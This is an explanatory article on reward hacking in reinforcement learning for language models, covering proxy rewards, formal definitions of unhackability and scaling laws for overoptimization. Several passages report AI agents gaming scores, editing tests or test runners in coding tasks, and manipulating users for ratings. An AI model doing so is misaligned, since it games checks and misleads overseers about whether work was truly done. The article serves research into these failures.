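# Reward Hacking and Unhackable Rewards: When Self-Improving Training Is Safe to Scale

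## What are reward signals, and what does it mean to game one?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its behaviour a score, called the reward, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers developed much of the method on games, where scores are easy to obtain. Developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) now apply it to models that have already learned to predict text. The method needs a score for every attempt, but nobody has an exact score for most tasks people care about, so developers use an approximate one. A model can sometimes raise this approximate score without doing the task, which is called reward hacking.

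### The training loop

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a way to train a language model to repair faulty software. The training tasks come from real repairs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An automated pipeline splits each repair into the change that fixed the fault and the tests that came with it, then restores the code to its faulty state. Before a task enters training, the pipeline checks that the tests fail on the faulty code and pass on the repaired code. The model receives a description of the fault, reads files, runs commands and edits the code until it stops. A script then runs the tests and returns pass or fail.

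The policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. For a language model, it is the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The output is whatever the model produces, in this example a changed code base. The reward is the number that output receives, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In the update, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that outputs with high rewards become more probable and outputs with low rewards less so. The updated model then tries more tasks and the cycle repeats. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle and points out that the reward need not be differentiable. Any process that returns a number can supply it, even a test script that doesn't show how to fix a failing answer.

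One common way to turn scores into an update is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to do mathematics. The model answers the same question many times, 64 times in that work, and each answer receives a score. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each answer:

advantage = (reward of this answer − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

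If two patches out of eight pass their tests, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing patch gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. A positive advantage means that an answer scored above the group's mean (*OR Else*, 2026). In the simplest version, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a useless line in a passing patch as much as the line that fixed the bug. If all eight patches pass or all eight fail, their scores are identical and the group contributes no signal.

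Most training recipes also keep the model near its starting point. In Clay and colleagues' version, training maximises the average of r/c − KL, where r is the reward, c is a constant, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from the original. A larger c gives the reward less weight, so the model stays closer to the original.

Another limit is that an update can only reinforce what the model actually produces. Clay and colleagues tried to train several models to output one exact line from a film, with full credit for the line and none for anything else. A model that already produced the line about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps, then learned the task. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. Partial credit for near misses can help a model learn even behaviour that it almost never shows at the start.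 The same limit presumably applies to exploits, so a trick can become more common if the policy samples it a few times, but not if the policy never samples it.

### True reward and proxy reward

People who train a coding model to fix faults want the fault gone and the rest of the program intact. A score that measured exactly that would be the true reward, but it is usually unavailable during training. The score used instead, such as whether the code passes tests, is the proxy reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a proxy as misspecified if it puts even one pair of outputs in a different order than the true reward does. A proxy can therefore give every output the wrong score without being misspecified, as long as it ranks them correctly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a related, more exact criterion: a proxy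 and a true reward are "unhackable" if no change of policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

The reward signal often differs from the intended goal for mundane reasons. In the Qwen Team's coding tasks, the real purpose of a repair may depend on an offline discussion that the model cannot see, and some tests require the output to contain a typo. A test suite can pass a wrong patch, so that training reinforces the wrong behaviour, or fail a correct one, so that training discourages the right behaviour.

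### Where rewards come from

The oldest source of reward signals is a rule that a person writes, such as the points in a video game or a formula for how close a robot's arm is to its target. Even trivial rules need careful design. In the film-line experiment, Clay and colleagues rewarded the model whenever the target line appeared anywhere in its output, and had to add a penalty for length because a model could otherwise ramble until the line appeared.

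For qualities like helpfulness or tone, no one knows how to write the rule, and developers train a reward model, a neural network that scores outputs. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the network's scores for the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Fitting means adjusting the network until it gives high probability to the choices people made. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so a score of 5 means nothing by itself.

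A reward model is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. He calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective". A variant replaces the human judges with another language model, which sometimes scores answers against a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer contains. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, covers their use where no automatic check exists. It also covers their use alongside automatic checks, since checking only the final answer doesn't assess the reasoning.

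The remaining source of reward is a verifier, an automatic check that accepts or rejects an output. Verifiers include test suites and programs that compare a final answer with a known solution or check a formal proof line by line. Training against one is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which Lambert describes as the newest stage of language model training. RLVR looks much harder to game than RLHF, because a program that runs either passes its tests or does not. Wang and colleagues object that the check usually covers only the final answer, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

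### Search, self-play and self-improvement

Rewards are also used after training. In best-of-n, the simplest form of search, the model produces n outputs and the system keeps the one a scorer rates highest. Tree search applies the scorer to partial answers. The system proposes several next steps, scores each, extends the promising ones and drops the rest. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen et al., 2025) lists both among the uses of reward models, along with choosing training data and training the policy itself. Search alone doesn't change the model, but it depends on the scorer just as training does, because it selects the output with the highest score whether or not that score is deserved.

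In self-play, a system produces its own opponents or tasks and learns from the results, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did in chess and Go. Language models can do something similar. Such training is self-improving because the model writes its own training data and the reward determines which data to keep. The Qwen Team did this with web pages. For each request, a model wrote four candidate pages, an automated judge clicked through and scored them, and the team used the scores to choose which to train on. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

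The training loop works better when the data come from the current model. *DeepSeekMath* compared training on correct answers from the starting model with training on correct answers from the current one. The two did about equally well at first, but the second did clearly better later on. *DeepSeekMath* also warns that all of these methods treat the reward as correct, though no one can guarantee that it is, especially on very hard tasks. Its example is PRM800K, a dataset in which trained annotators carefully marked the steps of mathematical solutions. The paper estimates that about 20% of the annotations were wrong.

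### The boat race

The standard example of reward hacking is an older one that doesn't involve a language model. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent they trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players understand that the goal is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei had assumed that the score would be a good enough measure of how well the agent raced.

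The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon and drove in a large circle, knocking over three targets and timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track. On average, it scored 20% higher than human players.

The reward in CoastRunners worked as written. It counted targets, and the policy hit a great many. DeepMind (2020) treats the points as a shaping reward, which rewards steps along the way and is meant to make the real goal easier to learn. Shaping is safe if it is "potential-based", which roughly means that the agent loses by moving back whatever it gained by moving forward, so a full loop earns nothing. The targets in CoastRunners gave points on every lap, so circling became the best policy available. Judged by score alone, the agent would have seemed better than people at boat racing.

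Developers do not want an agent that is limited to ordinary play. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) contrasts the boat with move 37 of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. Both behaviours were surprising and raised the reward. Only the designers' intent separates them, and the reward was supposed to express that intent.

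### Gaming and tampering

The boat exploited what its scoring system measured, but an agent could also interfere with the scoring system itself. Leike and colleagues call the first reward gaming and the second reward tampering, and use "reward hacking" for both. Their example of tampering is Super Mario World, where certain sequences of moves let a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes how an agent might alter the program that computes the reward, the human feedback that trains this program, or the information about the world that the program receives.

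Gaming a score and overwriting it need different fixes. A better score fixes gaming, for example by rewarding the boat for finishing the race. It doesn't stop an agent that can overwrite the score, so for that problem Leike and colleagues recommend securing the software, the hardware and the feedback.

In practice, gaming is hard to separate from tampering, and researchers draw the line in different places. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, classifies two cases as reward gaming. One is a boat race. In the other, an agent must water tomatoes but can step into a bucket that changes its own observations, so that every tomato appears watered. Everitt and colleagues would count the bucket as tampering, since it corrupts the information that the reward depends on. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) treats tampering as an advanced form of gaming, which makes the difference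 one of degree. Models that learn to manipulate users into giving good ratings are also hard to classify, because the rating can be seen as a flawed score, or the user as part of the machinery that the model has altered. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) calls this "feedback gaming" and reserves "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person, but acknowledges that the mathematics allows either description.

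Gaming and tampering are even harder to tell apart in coding models, because the tests often sit in the same workspace as the code. Writing code to fit only the visible tests is gaming, and editing the tests is tampering. Looking up the original repair online is not clearly either, since the tests are intact and the patch may well be correct. The Qwen Team counts all of these as reward hacking. In an automated review of one model's attempts, it found overfitting to visible tests in 30% of them, interference with the program that runs the tests in 8.25%, interference with the tests themselves in 3.69%, and retrieval of an existing solution in 4.32%. These figures count how often the behaviour occurred, whether or not it earned the pass. In 2018, Leike and colleagues called the known examples of tampering somewhat contrived, but the Qwen Team found tampering in routine training.

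A boat going in circles is harmless, and anyone watching the screen can see what went wrong. In self-improving training, the same kind of mistake compounds because each new model learns from the behavior that earned the last one a high reward. A developer who follows only the score sees what looks like steady progress. More computing power speeds this up just as it speeds up real learning. This is the basis for the claim that self-improving training is only as safe to scale as its reward is reliable.

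## When is a reward signal unhackable?

Almost every proxy reward differs from the true reward somewhere, and many of these differences look harmless. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Joar Skalse, Nikolaus Howe, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and David Krueger look for proxies that are safe to optimise with any optimiser. Their criterion covers every possible change of policy because nobody can predict the path a training run will take.

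### The definition

Their definition compares averages, not single outputs. Let J_proxy(π) be the average proxy reward that a policy π earns, and J_true(π) its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some pair, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable on a set of policies if no switch from one policy π in the set to another, π′, raises the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. Both the rise and the fall must be strict, so an unhackable proxy may rise while the true reward stays the same. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) restates the definition for language models, where each average is taken over the prompts and the model's outputs.

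Two kinds of unhackable proxy are easy to find but useless. Skalse and colleagues call a reward trivial if every policy earns the same average from it. Training can't increase a trivial reward, so a model can't hack it, but it can't learn from it either. Two rewards are equivalent if they put all policies in the same order. A proxy equivalent to the true reward is also unhackable, but a developer who had one would have no problem to solve. Whether any useful unhackable proxy lies between these two extremes depends heavily on which policies are in the set.

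### A cleaning robot

Suppose a robot can clean any combination of the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room it cleans, or [1, 1, 1]. The designer leaves out the kitchen and uses the proxy [1, 1, 0].

This proxy is unhackable if the robot follows a fixed plan. Any change of plan that raises the proxy must add at least one point from the attic and bedroom. It can lose at most the kitchen's one point, so the true reward never falls.

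If the designer leaves out the bedroom as well, the proxy becomes [1, 0, 0] and is hackable. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, but their true rewards are 1 and 2, respectively.

Rounding can also make a proxy hackable. If the true rewards for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy [1, 1, 1] is unhackable. If the kitchen's true reward rises to 3, the same proxy becomes hackable. It gives 2 for cleaning the attic and bedroom and 1 for cleaning only the kitchen, while the true rewards are 2.5 and 3.

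Skalse and colleagues' rule of thumb, that a proxy can omit details if together they matter less than any detail it keeps, is not reliable. Suppose the true rewards for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are [1, 1.5, 0.8], and the proxy rewards are [1, 1.5, 0]. The omitted kitchen is worth less than either of the other rooms. But cleaning the bedroom earns 1.5 under both rewards, while cleaning the attic and kitchen earns 1 on the proxy and 1.8 in truth, so the proxy prefers the wrong option. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that the exact condition doesn't reduce to a simple rule. The designer has to make sure that the proxy and the true reward never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders, and a house with 20 rooms has over a million sets.

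### Policies that act at random

So far the robot has followed fixed plans. A language model assigns probabilities to its outputs, so we should let the robot act at random too.

Suppose the agent cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing. It earns 0.5 on both the proxy [1, 1, 0] and the true reward. If it always cleans only the kitchen, it earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Switching from the kitchen policy to the attic policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so the proxy that was safe for fixed plans is now hackable.

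Always cleaning the attic and always cleaning the kitchen have the same true reward, but the attic policy has a higher proxy reward. If the robot can only follow fixed plans, no switch between plans raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If plans can be random, the tie makes the proxy hackable. For example, a robot that skips the attic one time in a hundred has a true reward of 0.99, just below the kitchen policy's, but its proxy reward is still far above the kitchen policy's.

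Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this. A set of policies contains an "open subset" if it includes some policy together with every slightly altered version of it. On any such set, any unhackable pair of non-trivial rewards must be equivalent. If a system may act at random, the set of all its policies contains an open subset, so the only useful unhackable proxies are those that order policies exactly as the true reward does.

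The reason is that average reward is linear in what Skalse and colleagues call visit counts. A policy's visit count for an action in a given situation is how often the policy can be expected to take that action there, with later steps counting for less. Its average reward is each action's reward times its visit count, added up. For the robot, the visit counts amount to the chances a, b and k of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen:

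true reward = a + b + k

proxy reward = a + b

Each policy can be represented as a point in a space with these three chances as coordinates. The policies that tie with a given policy on the true reward form a plane through its point, and those that tie with it on the proxy form another. If the planes differ, they cut the space into four wedges, and in one of them the proxy is higher and the true reward is lower than at the original point. For example, adding 0.1 to the chance of cleaning the attic and taking 0.2 off the chance of cleaning the kitchen raises the proxy by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by 0.1. Such a change is possible from any policy that has a little room to move in every direction.

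The wedge closes only when the planes coincide, which means the two rewards rank exactly the same policies as equal. The rewards then order the policies either identically or in exact reverse, and a reversed order is hackable. Because the planes are flat, agreement in a tiny region extends to the whole space, so the theorem holds even on a small open subset.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the theorem to errors in a system's model of its environment. It also reaches the same result with an argument closer to how training works. At each policy, each average reward has a gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. Unless the two gradients point the same way, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other. If they point the same way everywhere, the rewards are equivalent.

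### How exact a proxy has to be

To satisfy the theorem, a proxy must do more than rank outputs correctly. When a language model answers a single prompt, its average reward is linear in the probabilities of its possible answers, so an equivalent proxy must be the true reward times a positive constant, possibly plus another constant. In tasks with several steps, the proxy can also differ by potential-based shaping, since this changes every policy's average reward by the same amount.

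Suppose the true reward is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.2 for a partly right one and 1 for a right one, while the proxy gives 0, 0.8 and 1. The proxy ranks all three answers correctly, so it is not misspecified in Wang and colleagues' sense, but it is still hackable. A model that is right half the time and wrong the other half averages 0.5 on both rewards, while one that always gives the partly right answer gets 0.8 on the proxy but only 0.2 on the true reward.

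Verifiers fail the test just as easily. If a verifier accepts a single wrong answer, a model that always gives that answer is never right but scores higher than a model that is right half the time and fails otherwise. A verifier that accepts no wrong answers but rejects one right answer is also hackable. A model that always gives the rejected answer would score higher if it switched to giving an accepted answer half the time and a wrong answer the other half, even though it would then be right less often.

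Skalse and colleagues consider two ways to exclude bad policies, which a competent training algorithm would not settle on. Neither avoids the problem, because each leaves a set of policies that still contains open subsets. The first keeps only policies whose average reward is within some small margin of the best possible. The second keeps only nearly deterministic policies, which take one action with at least some high probability in every situation.

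For example, the robot can get a reward of at most 2 under the proxy [1, 1, 0]. A policy that always cleans the bedroom and kitchen, and cleans the attic 95% of the time, gets a proxy reward of 1.95 and a true reward of 2.95. A policy that always cleans the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen gets 2 on both. Both policies are nearly deterministic and nearly optimal on the proxy, but switching from the first to the second raises the proxy reward by 0.05 and lowers the true reward by 0.95.

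This creates a problem for designers who want a reward that covers only a narrow task, such as washing dishes, and is still safe to maximise. If the true reward covers everything people care about, the dishwashing reward is a proxy that leaves out almost all of it, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that the two "will invariably be hackable". They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy separately before anyone deploys it.

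### When the set of policies is finite

The answer is different if the system can choose from only finitely many policies. The cleaning robot, for example, has only eight fixed plans. A developer who picks one of ten saved versions of a model by its score is also choosing from a finite set, even though each version acts at random.

Theorem 2 of *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* states that on a finite set of policies, every true reward has a proxy that is unhackable, not trivial and not equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its opposite. Along the way, the order of some pair of policies must flip, and the pair has to tie just before it does. The proof takes the reward at the first such tie as the proxy, since a tie does not count as hacking.

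The robot's proxy is exactly at this point. If we start from [1, 1, 1] and slowly lower the kitchen's value, no two options that the true reward ranks strictly become tied until the proxy reaches [1, 1, 0], where cleaning the kitchen scores the same as doing nothing. If we lower the value any further, the proxy penalises a clean kitchen, which makes it hackable.

As first published, the theorem was slightly too broad because it required only that two policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that the visit counts must also not all lie on a single line. For example, a robot might have three policies, which clean the whole house never, half the time or always. Any reward that is linear in visit counts must rise steadily across these three policies, fall steadily or stay the same. A non-trivial proxy must therefore rank them exactly as the true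 reward does or in exactly the reverse order. The visit counts of two policies always lie on a line, so the theorem fails for the smallest sets it was meant to cover. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls this a minor oversight, since the condition is easy to meet and the rest of the proof stands.

Skalse and colleagues also define a stricter relation, called simplification. Policies that tie on the true reward must also tie on the proxy, and policies that differ on the true reward may tie on the proxy but never reverse order. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is not a simplification even for fixed plans, because it distinguishes the attic from the kitchen and the true reward does not. Simplifications can be very limited. In an environment with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies, a simplification can tie two of them, but tying three forces the fourth to tie as well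 and leaves nothing to learn.

Finite sets of policies offer little reassurance. Theorem 2 guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but a developer may not have found it, and the proof starts from the true reward, which the developer lacks. Training a neural network also moves through a continuous range of policies, even if the developer later chooses from a short list.

### What the definition leaves out

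Skalse and colleagues describe their own definition as strict, "arguably too strict", partly because it treats the two rewards symmetrically. A pair is hackable if some behaviour earns a high proxy reward and a low true reward, or the reverse. The reverse case is usually harmless. In their example, a robot that solves climate change while it learns to wash dishes would earn little from a dishwashing reward but a very high true reward, and training on dishes will almost certainly never find this behaviour. They make an exception for simple behaviours of this kind. A model might find one early in training, which would lead its developers to trust the proxy, and then lose it as the proxy reward rises further.

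The definition also doesn't account for how much true reward is lost. In the cleaning example, the proxy [1, 1, 0.999] is hackable once the robot may act at random. But the two rewards never differ by more than 0.001, so true reward can never fall by more than that when the proxy rises. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting only losses above some tolerance, or weighting each pair of policies by how likely it is to come up in training, but they leave both ideas to later work.

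A reward is hackable if a bad step exists, whether or not training takes it. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt built flawed proxies by hand for several simulated tasks, and Skalse and colleagues report that optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Theorem 1 suggests that practically any such proxy is hackable, so it cannot explain why the other four settings showed no reward hacking.

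### Measuring against a baseline

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that a definition almost no proxy can satisfy is of little use to people who have to work with one. They want a definition that separates a reasonable proxy from a reward that was never any good, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. They also want it to set a level below which a result counts as hacking, so that not every mediocre outcome is classed as hacked.

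They take both from a baseline policy, which might be a model of ordinary human behaviour or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the baseline produces. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the baseline. The proxy is hackable if this is the case for some policy that maximises it:

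J_true(optimised policy) < J_true(baseline policy)

One test case is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is to minimise total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway moving freely and left drivers stuck on the ramps indefinitely.

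In all five of Laidlaw and colleagues' tests, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the baseline, but unrestricted optimisation of the proxy then pushed the true reward below the baseline's. The figures are medians over five runs. Higher is better, and each task has its own scale.

| Task | Baseline | Optimised for the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
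| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Language model (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | not run |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

The language-model row needs some caution because its "true" reward was a larger reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could hack this model too, so they did not train on it. The traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks came from earlier research on reward hacking, so the results show that the definition fits known cases, but they don't measure how often ordinary proxies fail.

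When hackability is defined relative to a baseline, the result depends on how good the baseline is, because a better starting policy leaves more true reward to lose. Suppose the cleaning robot starts by cleaning each room half the time, independently of the others, for an average true reward of 1.5. The proxy [1, 1, 0] has a correlation of about 0.82 with the true reward. Maximising it guarantees a clean attic and bedroom, which are worth 2, so the proxy isn't hackable in this sense. The proxy [1, 0, 0] still has a correlation of about 0.58, but a robot can maximise it by cleaning only the attic and end up with 1. Now suppose the robot starts by cleaning each room 90% of the time, for an average of 2.7. The correlations are the same, but [1, 1, 0] is now hackable too, since a robot that maximises it may end up with only 2.

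Comparing a policy with the baseline also misses some losses. If the true reward climbs early in training and then falls most of the way back, the final policy may still beat the baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues would not count that as hacking, though the developer has lost most of what training had gained. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use a stricter standard in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy misspecified if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the best policy available.

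Laidlaw and colleagues use their definition to derive a penalty that keeps a policy close to its baseline. The definition is useful even without the penalty because it locates the danger in behavior that is rare under the baseline. Human drivers hardly ever stop on an on-ramp for good, so the correlation under normal driving provided little information about what happens when cars do.

### The formal and the everyday sense

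When people call a reward unhackable in conversation, they usually mean that the optimiser cannot reach any errors the reward has. The formal definition is stricter and requires that the reward and the true objective never rank two policies in opposite orders. A test suite with one obscure hole is therefore formally hackable from the start, even though people would call it unhackable until a model finds the hole.

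In the formal sense, "unhackable" describes two rewards and a set of policies, and it holds however strong the optimiser is. In the everyday sense, it describes a particular training run, so it also depends on the starting model, the algorithm and the length of training. The two senses agree if the proxy is exact on every output the policies in the set can produce. A language model rarely gives any output a probability of exactly zero, so if the proxy scores an output wrongly, some policy close to the current one will make that output slightly more likely, and the formal definition still applies.

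*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such errors matter. It studies policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, in a simplified setting with one prompt and exact updates. An output's influence on the policy is its probability times its advantage, so an output that is very rare at the start has almost no influence, even if the proxy greatly overrates it. This holds even when the update accounts for every possible output, not just those the model samples.

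Some errors in a proxy reward can even help training. If a model already gives a mediocre answer often, training can make that answer more likely and delay progress for a long time. A proxy that underrates the answer steers the model towards better ones. Such a proxy is hackable in the formal sense, yet Shang and colleagues prove that training on it can raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. The dangerous errors are mostly overestimates, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues observe that most known examples of reward hacking involve proxies that overrate some behaviour.

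Shang and colleagues also calculate how rare a mis-scored output must be for its error not to matter. Training on the proxy and training on the true reward give nearly the same policy as long as

starting probability of the mis-scored outputs ≤ 2ε / (Δ × e^(10B²T))

Here ε is how much the developer will let the two policies differ, Δ is the largest scoring error, B measures the size of the numerical features the model uses to represent outputs, and T is the length of training. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a run that doesn't meet it may still turn out fine. Because T is in the exponent, the condition quickly gets stricter as training gets longer. If B is 1, extending training from T = 1 to T = 2 makes the permitted probability about 22,000 times smaller. In self-improving training, an output that was too rare to matter in the first round may be common by the tenth.

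## Why does stronger optimisation turn small scoring errors into failures?

An output can score highly because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, and training and search favour it either way. Stronger optimisation finds more good outputs and more overrated ones. The effect on the true reward depends on which kind is more common among the very highest scores.

### Selecting for errors

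Suppose each output's score is its true quality plus a random error, where quality and error are independent and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A system that draws 100 outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one gets an average score of about 3.5, half from quality and half from error. The scorer's errors average zero over all outputs, but the winning output's error averages nearly 1.8, because a large positive error helps an output win. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

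Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normally distributed, independent errors. If quality and error both average zero, then

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

In this model, more optimisation never lowers quality. If the system draws 10,000 outputs instead of 100, the quality of the highest-scoring output rises from 1.8 to 2.7. Its score rises to about 5.4 and overstates its quality by a wider margin.

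Stronger optimisation lowers quality only if the scoring errors are worse among top-scoring answers than elsewhere. Khalaf and colleagues built such a case from 60,000 answers to one prompt. The proxy was exact except on its top-scoring 5% of answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true score. A single random answer has a 5% chance of being in that group. The best of 10 by proxy score has about a 40% chance, and the best of 50 about a 92% chance. By n = 50, a softer selection rule, which sometimes picks a lower-scoring answer, got about 10% more true reward than best-of-n.

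The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind it, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises. Regressional Goodhart is the normal-error case above, which *Embedded Agency* illustrates with choosing basketball players by height alone. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes outputs out of the range where score and quality went together. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns from typical answers that longer is better, then keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. In causal Goodhart, the score tracks something that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.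 In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the proxy.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues wanted to know how far a developer can optimise against a reward model before quality drops. Asking people to judge outputs at every stage would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward, which they call the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

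The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. Two simple curves fit the gold reward well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, whose gold reward is set to 0. The coefficient a determines how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b determines how quickly errors outweigh that gain. Both coefficients differ between the two methods and between reward models.

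Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error rather than by derivation. Still, the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They acknowledge that the formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep climb.

### A worked example

For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n:

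KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Take a = 1 and b = 0.25 as illustrative values, so that the gold reward is d − 0.25d².

| d | KL | Samples (n) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The true reward peaks at 147 samples. By 22,000 samples it has fallen back to its level at six samples, and at 24 million it is no better than if the system had taken the first answer. A developer who saw only the proxy score could not tell that anything had changed at 147.

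The decline in this example is slow, since losing the whole gain takes about 160,000 times as many samples as reaching the peak. Best-of-n never changes the model, so its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning updates the policy at each step, and in Gao and colleagues' runs its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. It also needed much more divergence than best-of-n to improve or damage the gold reward. The same KL therefore means something different for each method, and Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare them. When they plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

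### Larger reward models and more data

Larger proxies gave a higher peak and a slower decline. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same coefficient a for every proxy size, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. In the best-of-n formula, halving b while holding a constant doubles the peak reward and quadruples the divergence at which it occurs.

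More data also helped, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Beyond that, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Using four times as many comparisons made a large difference to the gold reward, but training on the same comparisons four times had no effect on it.

Gao and colleagues found that policy size mattered surprisingly little. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion because it started better. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same. They tested only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence that a more capable policy is no better at finding scoring errors.

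"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes most of the decline in gold reward to extremal Goodhart. Regressional Goodhart alone can't explain it, because under the rule for normal errors the gold reward always rises with the proxy. The experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not any gap between the gold model and what people want.

### Why the shape of the error matters

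Two reward models can have the same average error and still fail in different ways, because optimisation selects for the largest errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how this depends on the tail of the error distribution, or how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, huge errors are extremely rare, while in a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as its size increases.

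Suppose scoring errors are heavy-tailed, with a 1/t³ chance of an error larger than t. A policy could behave exactly like the starting model 99.99% of the time and produce outputs with errors above 100,000 the rest of the time. This raises the average proxy reward by at least 10. The policy's KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.0024, because changing behaviour in one case out of 10,000 adds very little KL, even when the new behaviour was almost impossible before. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 10 would require a KL of at least 50.

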